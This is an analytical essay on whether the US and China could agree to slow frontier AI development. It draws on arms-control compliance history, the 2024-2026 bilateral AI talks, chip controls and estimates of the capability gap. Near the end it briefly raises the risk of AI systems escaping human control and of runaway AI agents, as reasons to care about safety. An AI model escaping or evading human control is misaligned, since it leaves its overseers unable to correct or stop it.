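| Versailles, 1919 | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 | Secret German rearmament, partly on Soviet soil | Inspectors, the press and German politicians | Protests, then open rearmament from 1935 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Satellites and other intelligence | Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites, 1983 | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
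| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Russian 9M729 cruise missile | American intelligence | US accusation in 2014 and withdrawal in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Inspections and exchanges of data | None known of the main limits | – | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023 | Russia refused inspections, then stopped sharing data | Russia did it openly | The US withheld data in return; expired in 2026 |

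The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go, and designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands. Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles as an example of the behavior they expect from China, but the Allies imposed that treaty and accepted no equivalent limits themselves. The inspections also worked better than this history suggests. According to Coe and Vaynman, both Britain and France thought close supervision had been effective, and the British worried about what they would miss once it ended. The Allies' greater failure was their response in 1935, when Hitler announced that he had an air force and was reintroducing conscription. Within months, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build beyond the Versailles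 limits.

The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union broke this rule by building the Krasnoyarsk radar deep inside Siberia, and claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space. Critics are right that this was a major violation, but satellites could photograph the enormous building, and the Soviet Union never put the radar into service. The United States kept to the treaty throughout the dispute and withdrew only in 2002, because it wanted to build missile defences.

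The INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to stealth technology and radar plants. Coe and Vaynman recount in an appendix that the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

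The eventual solution was much narrower. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the inspections would catch enough. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mainly hiding disorganisation, not military secrets. The head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, had objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame".

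Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The worst dispute of the inspection years concerned several dozen banned missiles that Moscow had given to East European allies before it signed. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and American intelligence officials believe that Russia began developing the 9M729 missile in the mid-2000s. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty. The timing is consistent with inspections having deterred cheating, though Russia had also become more hostile by then. American officials had another reason to leave the treaty, because China had never joined and could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

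START is the best case for supporters of mutual restraint. The United States and Russia both met its limits on long-range nuclear weapons by the 2001 deadline, and their disputes mostly concerned inspection procedures. Under New START, they carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections during its war in Ukraine, so the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was staying within the warhead limit. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* quotes an American report that the lack of access had left "significant gaps" in the United States' ability to monitor Russian forces.

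The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. These cases partly support that complaint. The United States did publicly accuse Moscow over both the radar and the missile, but six years passed between the discovery of the radar and the Soviet admission, and five between the accusation over the missile and the American withdrawal. These delays did little damage because neither weapon changed the nuclear balance. In Gan's example of an AI pause, the compliant country has at most a year to respond, so delays that long would be disastrous even if inspectors found the violation on the first day.

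### The American case against Moscow

US law requires the president to report to Congress every year on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024). Over decades, such reports have accused Moscow of breaking agreements on biological and chemical weapons, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights. Critics can fairly call this a pattern, and Moscow eventually admitted two of the most serious violations, the biological weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

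The reports are still the judgements of one government with a stake in the findings, and that government also assesses its own compliance. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, written during Trump's first term, the Federation of American Scientists complained that the latest report offered little evidence and pointed out that the administration was abandoning arms agreements. Giving proper notice and withdrawing isn't cheating, but Beijing could reasonably ask how long the United States would stay in an AI agreement.

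### China's own record

Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would cheat, citing mainly its conduct in trade, where they say it takes the benefits of agreements and uses state power to avoid the obligations. Its record in arms control is more limited and more mixed. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but none of these treaties limits the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has refused to join nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up.

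China has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. The State Department nevertheless says it cannot certify Chinese compliance, because of China's research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses. It also says it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated an old biological weapons programme, which China denies having had. The United States has published no evidence for these suspicions comparable to the evidence about Biopreparat.

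In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets for uranium centrifuges at a plant that international inspectors did not monitor. Under American pressure, China promised in 1996 not to help such plants again. In February 2026, a senior State Department official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the international body that monitors for nuclear tests said its sensors had not detected one. China has signed the treaty banning such tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

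The closest precedents for China limiting its forces are border agreements. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to cap troops near their shared borders and allow inspections, and that agreement has caused little trouble. India, however, says China broke agreements from 1993 and 1996 by massing troops on their disputed border in 2020, before a clash that killed 20 Indian soldiers. China blames India. Beijing has therefore kept a limit when relations were good and, by India's account, broken one when they were not, and a rivalry over AI looks more like the Indian case.

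### What base rate a reader can use

Both camps choose examples that favour them. Critics cite breaches that became famous because they were large and were discovered, and rarely mention START. Supporters such as Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, say verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. But governments tend to sign treaties that are easy to check or that limit weapons they can do without, as the superpowers did with missile defences in 1972. Good compliance with such treaties would be weak evidence that the US and China would keep to a limit on something both badly want. Undiscovered violations also make the record look better than it is.

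The evidence therefore gives no useful estimate of how likely rivals would be to keep to an AI agreement. Vaynman's 225 agreements also cannot show how often negotiations succeed, because nobody knows how many times rivals considered a limit and gave up.

The lifespans of the nuclear treaties are more informative. The four in the table lasted between 15 and 31 years, and the first known major breach of each came more than five years after it took effect. A five-year AI pause would be short by comparison. But Germany began breaking the Versailles treaty almost immediately, as did the Soviet Union with the Biological Weapons Convention.

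Vaynman and Volpe found that rivals reached agreements in four of 11 cases involving technologies whose military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for reaching any agreement, but the sample is small and the cases overlap. Two of the four agreements, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspections.

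## China's conduct in AI talks and the charge that it is buying time

China has accepted few limits on its weapons, so its record of keeping them says little about how it would treat an AI agreement. Critics therefore also point to its behavior in talks about AI. McGuire argues in detail that Beijing uses those talks to catch up. He led US policy on AI and China, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

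### McGuire's case for widening the lead first

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. A group that used AI to develop a biological weapon could threaten both countries, and he thinks they will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he believes China is more afraid of falling further behind the United States, so it comes to safety talks looking for technology.

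He considers three ways to change Beijing's priorities. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope for the best. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the superpowers, which signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within a year. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which he recommends.

Maximum pressure means closing every route by which Chinese companies get American computing power. At present they can buy some chips legally, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American equipment. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so domestic supply could replace little of what its companies lost. Beijing would then see American AI as a grave threat and would welcome a deal that limited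 it even modestly. In the meantime, officials could hold a dialogue that covered only safety, not export controls.

McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. His most direct evidence comes from the 2024 talks in Geneva.

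### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| 20 September 2026 | Officials in New York | First session of that dialogue; plans for an emergency hotline |
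| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, humans should be involved in major military decisions |

According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts to Geneva to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Official statements from the time partly support him. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, led the Chinese delegation, and his ministry said afterwards that the Chinese side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. But the ministry also listed officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator among the participants. The White House said the Americans had also raised a complaint, about China's misuse of AI.

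Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China, which published *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing a later agreement, so the meeting may have been more useful than McGuire's account suggests. McGuire calls the nuclear statement sensible but doubts it is a model for anything harder. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably a "class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other part of its armed forces.

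Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years. Scholars kept in touch, and CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) resulted from work that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution began in 2019.

The two governments described the result of the Beijing summit in May 2026 differently. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be a dialogue, and said the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

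The dialogue's first session took place in September, during eight hours of trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Lü Ningsi, a commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, says in 凤凰网's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场* (2026) that the Americans proposed the AI dialogue and made clear that it would not cover controls on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's commerce ministry said much less, calling the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations and promising to stay in close contact, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

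Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Lonergan points out that the AI measures have no enforcement or verification and would not slow innovation in either country. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

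The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Bessent had expected it to take place in Shenzhen, and it was still due on 17 November, two days before the summit there. EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The official Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no separate AI session. Officials might have met quietly, since Beijing had also said little about the New York session.

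Bessent did announce the understanding on military decisions the day after the summit. If he described it accurately, McGuire was too pessimistic to think that nuclear weapons would be the only case. But either government could make this promise while giving up little. An officer who approved an AI system's list of targets after a few seconds would still be "involved", and neither government can check what happens in the other's command centres. Xinhua's account of the meeting leaves out the understanding and reports only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control.

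### Smuggled chips and copied models

McGuire describes chip smuggling and distillation as parts of "an aggressive campaign to steal U.S. AI technology". There is good public evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said some of the money came from China.

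Most evidence about distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is well placed to notice such a pattern because it can see its own traffic, but it also competes with these developers and wants tighter controls on China. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the copying helped.

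These cases show that Chinese companies want American technology and that some will break American rules to get it. They are weaker evidence about the Chinese government's honesty in negotiations. The smugglers broke US law and the developers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of use, but neither group broke a promise Beijing had made to Washington. The cases are more relevant to whether Beijing would enforce a deal. A government that has not stopped its companies from evading American controls might be just as unable, or unwilling, to make them obey a pause.

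McGuire particularly fears that Washington will relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The United States has relaxed some of them, but mainly as part of a trade truce. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how Washington eased its controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips, while Beijing suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, five months before the two governments agreed to talk about AI. China therefore got those chips through its hold on minerals that American industry needs, without having to offer anything on AI safety.

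China then ordered few H200 chips. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. This weakens the claim that Beijing is talking mainly to get access to American chips, but does not disprove it. Chinese companies could rent better chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing may have been holding out for permission to buy something more advanced. If so, the talks did not help it get that permission. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on rented chips, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

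The structure of the talks does support McGuire, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, where Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng also bargain over tariffs and minerals. American officials can keep chip controls off the AI agenda, but the same people may still discuss them in the trade sessions. A dialogue run by technical agencies with no power over trade would make that kind of exchange harder.

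### Beijing's charge against Washington

Chinese officials and commentators accuse the United States of the same tactic, saying that American talk of slowing down is a way to hold China back. In September, Amodei published an essay that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China. The commerce ministry in Beijing said the essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated an executive's personal essay as American policy, a day after Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown.

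The state-run Global Times gathered several Chinese experts to develop the charge. The technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while asking for restrictions to widen the American lead. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who dismissed the idea that any American company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Dodge and Hochberg make almost the same prediction about China.

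The Chinese suspicion has some basis. McGuire recommends pairing safety talks with an effort to get as far ahead as possible, and says China would have "little leverage" in the negotiations that followed. His proposal would use the talks much as the Global Times alleges. McGuire does not speak for the Trump administration, but he once ran this policy, and the administration has also talked about AI safety while tightening chip controls.

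Both accusations could be true, so neither refutes the other. But they make one common piece of evidence much weaker, namely that Chinese delegates raise chip controls at safety meetings. The delegates may be trying to obtain technology, or they may believe that the controls are the main sign of what the United States wants, and they would make the same complaint in either case.

China says the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this position on 28 September and said China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The position suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. But negotiations among nearly 200 countries take years, so they are a poor way to obtain American chips or to slow American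 companies quickly.

### Human control and the rules at home

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. China affirmed in its statement after the Washington summit that "AI must be kept under human control", and in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks. These statements commit China to very little, but the concern behind them may be real. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing also warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

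That concern competes with a strong wish to lead. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Beijing might sincerely want controllable AI and also want to have it before anyone else. The Trump administration says it wants roughly the same thing.

China's domestic AI rules are better evidence than its speeches, because the rules burden Chinese companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The service must also respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers therefore face requirements before release that American developers mostly do not.

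However, these rules mainly protect the party from unwelcome content. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not limit dangerous training runs. A framework that regulators backed in September 2025 discusses the risk of losing control of AI, but it is voluntary. Beijing's domestic record shows that it can restrain its AI companies when it wants to, which partly answers the fear that Chinese law could never enforce a treaty. But the record does not show that Beijing has slowed frontier development for safety.

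### Telling a stalling government from a wary one

Much of China's conduct in AI talks fits two explanations. China may be using the talks to delay or weaken the United States while it catches up, or it may sincerely want to reduce the dangers of AI but fear that the talks are a trap.

| Behaviour | If Beijing is buying time | If Beijing is sincere but wary | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining about chip controls in safety talks | Very likely | Likely | It did so in Geneva |
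| Joining talks that exclude chip controls | Less likely | Likely | It did so in September 2026 |
| Welcoming an American slowdown | Very likely | Likely, if the terms seem fair | It attacked Amodei's plan, which also called for chip controls |
| Restricting the release of dangerous open-weight models | Unlikely | Likely | Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in July 2026 |
| Reporting a serious accident at a Chinese lab | Unlikely | Possible | No known case |

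The Geneva talks are weak evidence that Beijing is stalling, because a government that was only wary would probably have complained about chip controls too. Suppose someone starts out thinking that stalling and wariness are equally likely. If a stalling government would complain 95% of the time and a wary one 80% of the time, hearing the complaint should raise the estimate of stalling only from 50% to 54%. If Beijing instead let American inspectors into a large data centre, which a stalling government might do 5% of the time and a wary one 30%, the estimate would fall from 50% to 14%. The percentages are invented, but acts that an insincere government would be reluctant to take are stronger evidence than complaints that either kind would make.

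China's reaction to Amodei's proposal is the hardest thing for critics to explain. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States, it had an opportunity in September 2026, when the heads of leading American labs were asking to slow down. It could have praised them, offered vague cooperation and let American politicians argue. Instead, its ministries attacked the proposal, and state media called the American companies insincere. Critics can reply that Beijing objected to the plan's chip controls and would have welcomed a slowdown without them. That is possible, but a government intent on delay could have welcomed the slowdown while rejecting the controls.

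The record on open-weight models is less flattering to China. The protocol that Bessent described in May would achieve little if criminals could download equally powerful open-weight models. A government that meant to keep such a promise would eventually have to stop its companies from publishing their most dangerous models. This would hurt China commercially, since free models are a large part of how it competes. Washington could easily observe whether China was doing this, because a company cannot publish a model in secret. If, after the two governments had agreed on a protocol, Chinese labs kept releasing models that could break into well-defended networks, the critics would have a much better example than Geneva.

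The talks have not bought China any time so far. American companies have not slowed down because of them, and Washington has continued to tighten chip controls. McGuire's warning therefore applies mainly to a later stage, if negotiators moved from discussing hotlines to discussing limits on AI and American officials held back new restrictions to protect the talks. He is sensible to warn against letting negotiations replace policy, and he advises continuing the talks while keeping the controls in place.

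### Three views of leverage

McGuire thinks China will negotiate seriously once it is far enough behind to be afraid, but a lead that large would take time to build. If American labs kept their present pace and Chinese labs slowed to half speed, an eight-month lead would take 20 months to grow to 18 months and 32 months to grow to 24. If Chinese development stopped completely, reaching those leads would still take 10 and 16 months respectively. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months would consider this too slow.

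A larger lead would also change American incentives. McGuire explains why a frightened China would want limits on American AI, but not why the United States would accept them when it was two years ahead. An administration that already speaks of dominance would probably be more reluctant with such a lead. His best answer might be that the United States would still want China's help in keeping AI from terrorists, and could offer modest limits on its own AI in return.

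China Books Review's *Before parity*, written a month before the Beijing summit, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues from nuclear history that a credible conversation about control "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". It also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI. The fear that McGuire expects to make China comply could therefore lead it to attack instead.

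*Before parity* recommends that Washington use its temporary advantage to establish some principles, without helping China catch up. For example, when a new model is clearly more capable than any before it, its developer would wait while others repaired their defences, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. The United States could also let selected Chinese firms have their software tested by Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and use would be capped, so China would get safer software without getting the model.

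Nuclear history supports each side on a different kind of agreement. When the superpowers signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They agreed to cap their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. If AI followed the same pattern, a large American lead would not prevent an incident channel, but a cap on training would have to wait until China was close to parity. This is only one precedent, though, and the gap in warheads in 1963 mattered less than a comparable gap in AI might, because both countries could already destroy each other's cities.

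Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein agree with *Before parity* that China's relative position is the obstacle, since they expect China to refuse permanent second place. They propose that the United States use "the threat of throttling" to push China towards a mutual deal. Their article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that China would escape the throttling by agreeing to slow down.

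Under maximum pressure, McGuire would tighten the controls whatever China did in the short run, so Beijing would gain nothing by offering a deal early. A threat, by contrast, gives Beijing a reason to agree, but only if it believes that Washington would go ahead if it refused and would hold back if it accepted. The new chip restrictions in November 2026 make it more believable that Washington would go ahead but less believable that it would hold back. Salib's bargain also has to offer China something better than second place, which would be hard to reconcile with McGuire's goal of keeping the United States far ahead.

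If Washington cut off more chips, Beijing could restrict minerals that American manufacturers need. That kind of pressure has already helped it win looser chip controls once. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that rare earths were again a focus of the New York talks and that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Both McGuire's plan and Salib's would therefore work better if the United States first found other suppliers of these minerals.

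## Who would gain from a slowdown

McGuire's and Salib's plans both depend on an American lead in AI, and many critics expect a slowdown to end that lead. These critics claim that China would move ahead and that Chinese leadership in AI would be far worse than American leadership. The first claim could be true without the second, and both apply more to some kinds of slowdown than to others.

### How far ahead the United States is

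The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, which is also McGuire's figure.

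The gap looks smaller when models are compared by score. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

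These percentages are hard to interpret. A 39-point gap that equals 2.7% implies scores of about 1,450. If those are chess-style ratings, which many public rankings use, the American model would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. On a test with a maximum score, a small gap can reflect a large difference, since a model that gets 94% of the answers right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97%. McGuire says capability doubles every four months, which would make an eight-month lag a fourfold difference, but the same two models could still score within 3% of each other.

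The lead also varies by task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American tester, warns that its cyber estimate is less certain than its others because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The coding result matters more for market share, and the cyber result matters more for national security.

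Public rankings also leave out models that companies hold back. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. The true American lead may therefore be larger than the published one, unless Chinese labs are holding back equally strong models.

The American advantage in compute is much greater. McGuire puts China's production of AI computing power in 2026 at about 2% of that of US firms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, before counting the chips that Google and Amazon design. Neither comparison includes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. Astral Codex Ten compared each side's total compute in November 2025 and put the American advantage at about tenfold, which it equated to a lead of one to two years.

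Chinese models are closer than that. Bloomberg's analysts attribute this to more efficient methods, while Anthropic attributes it to distillation and gaps in export controls. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said only one Chinese company could build near-frontier models, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. By the following summer, Zhipu and Moonshot had joined DeepSeek near the top. Chip controls may have kept the gap from narrowing further, but they have not kept Chinese companies away from the frontier.

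### If the United States stopped alone

If only American companies stopped, China would probably need longer than its current lag to catch up, because its developers learn partly from American work and would have less left to learn as they got closer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind that draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops alone.

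This is not a measurement of China. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement and calculated the 81% that would make them consistent. The useful part is the relationship between the three numbers. Let *u* be the follower's progress from the leader divided by its progress from its own research. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at a steady speed, catching up takes (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u* times as long as the original lead. That gives these catch-up times:

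| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 94% | 9 months | 18 months | 24 months |

Nobody knows which row describes China. Critics who say China mostly copies American AI are implying, perhaps unintentionally, that the United States could safely stop for longer. Those who think Chinese companies innovate well on their own have more reason to fear a unilateral pause. The formula also assumes copying is gradual, but a spy who stole a model's weights could close the gap in a day.

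In Gan's simulation, a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%, so China's participation makes little difference over the first year. But if the United States pauses alone for more than 12 months, China overtakes it. A mutual pause can continue, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7%.

Those results depend on the generous assumption that the first country to build AI better than top human experts can then stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%, almost as high as in a race. The benefit of any pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after it ends.

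### Why both capitals think the other would gain

A mutual pause would freeze the gap between the two countries' models, although a country that secretly broke the pause could pull ahead faster as compute grew. In September 2026, however, within days of Amodei's essay on pacing, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

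Trump and Chinese media were partly talking about different slowdowns, so both could be right. Trump was objecting to American companies slowing down, which could help China if Chinese companies carried on. The plan that Chinese media objected to also included tighter chip controls, which could help the United States.

Both could also be right about a single agreement, because a halt to frontier training would leave other parts of the competition running:

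| What might continue during a pause | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|
| Building chips and data centres | The United States |
| Spreading existing open-weight models | China |
| Training models weaker than the frontier | China |
| Stealing or distilling the best models | China |

Suppose the United States starts with ten times as much compute as China and doubles its stock in a year, while China adds only 2% as much as the United States does. The American advantage would grow from tenfold to almost seventeenfold. China would then resume development in a weaker position, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. Chinese purchases of American chips would reduce this effect.

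China is stronger in distribution. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that users downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model three billion times in six months. If the best closed models stopped improving, customers would have less reason to pay for them, and Chinese companies would have more time to establish their own models as the default in poorer countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, could help them do this.

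Who gains could depend even more on how the limit is worded. If neither country may train any new models, the American lead stays as it is. If neither may exceed the best American model, Chinese companies can keep training until they match it, and the lead disappears without anyone cheating. Finke's cap on training compute falls between the two, because it would hold back whichever country reached it first but let both keep improving their methods. American negotiators would presumably want the ban on new models, and Chinese negotiators the limit set at the best American model.

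A pause would also make model theft more valuable. A stolen model normally goes out of date within months, but during a pause it would remain the best in the world. The American government would therefore have good reason to help its companies protect their model weights before a pause began.

### Whether Chinese leadership would be worse

Those who argue that Chinese leadership in AI would be far worse point first to repression. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punish dissent, and that powerful AI might do this work instead. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. A government that no longer depended on police and soldiers would have less to fear if they refused orders, so its rule could last much longer.

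Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest and total control at home. Amodei fears that China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Anthropic says that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks.

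These arguments support different policies. Repression inside China depends mainly on how good Chinese AI is, not on whether American AI is better. With an eight-month lag, Beijing gets each new surveillance tool eight months after Washington could have had it. A race would bring those tools sooner, and a mutual pause would delay them, though China could keep using the ones it has. Automated repression is therefore a reason to deny China the technology, but a poor reason to prefer a race to a mutual pause. The military argument is a better reason to prefer a race, because the gap between American and Chinese AI matters militarily.

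*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that countries should be judged on whether they are aggressive, not on whether they are autocratic. It notes that Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The distinction between autocracy and aggression is fair, but Beijing does threaten Taiwan, and Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent.

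In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, since drones also require minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines. He is right that moving up a leaderboard would not be enough. But China has overtaken the United States in deploying robots, according to Hajdari, so it might turn a modest lead in AI into military power more easily than the United States could.

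### Losing control and concentrating power

If nobody can control an AI system, it matters little which country built it. Bauschard argues that Amodei forgets this when he warns that AI might escape human control but treats Chinese AI as a weapon that the Chinese state would reliably control.

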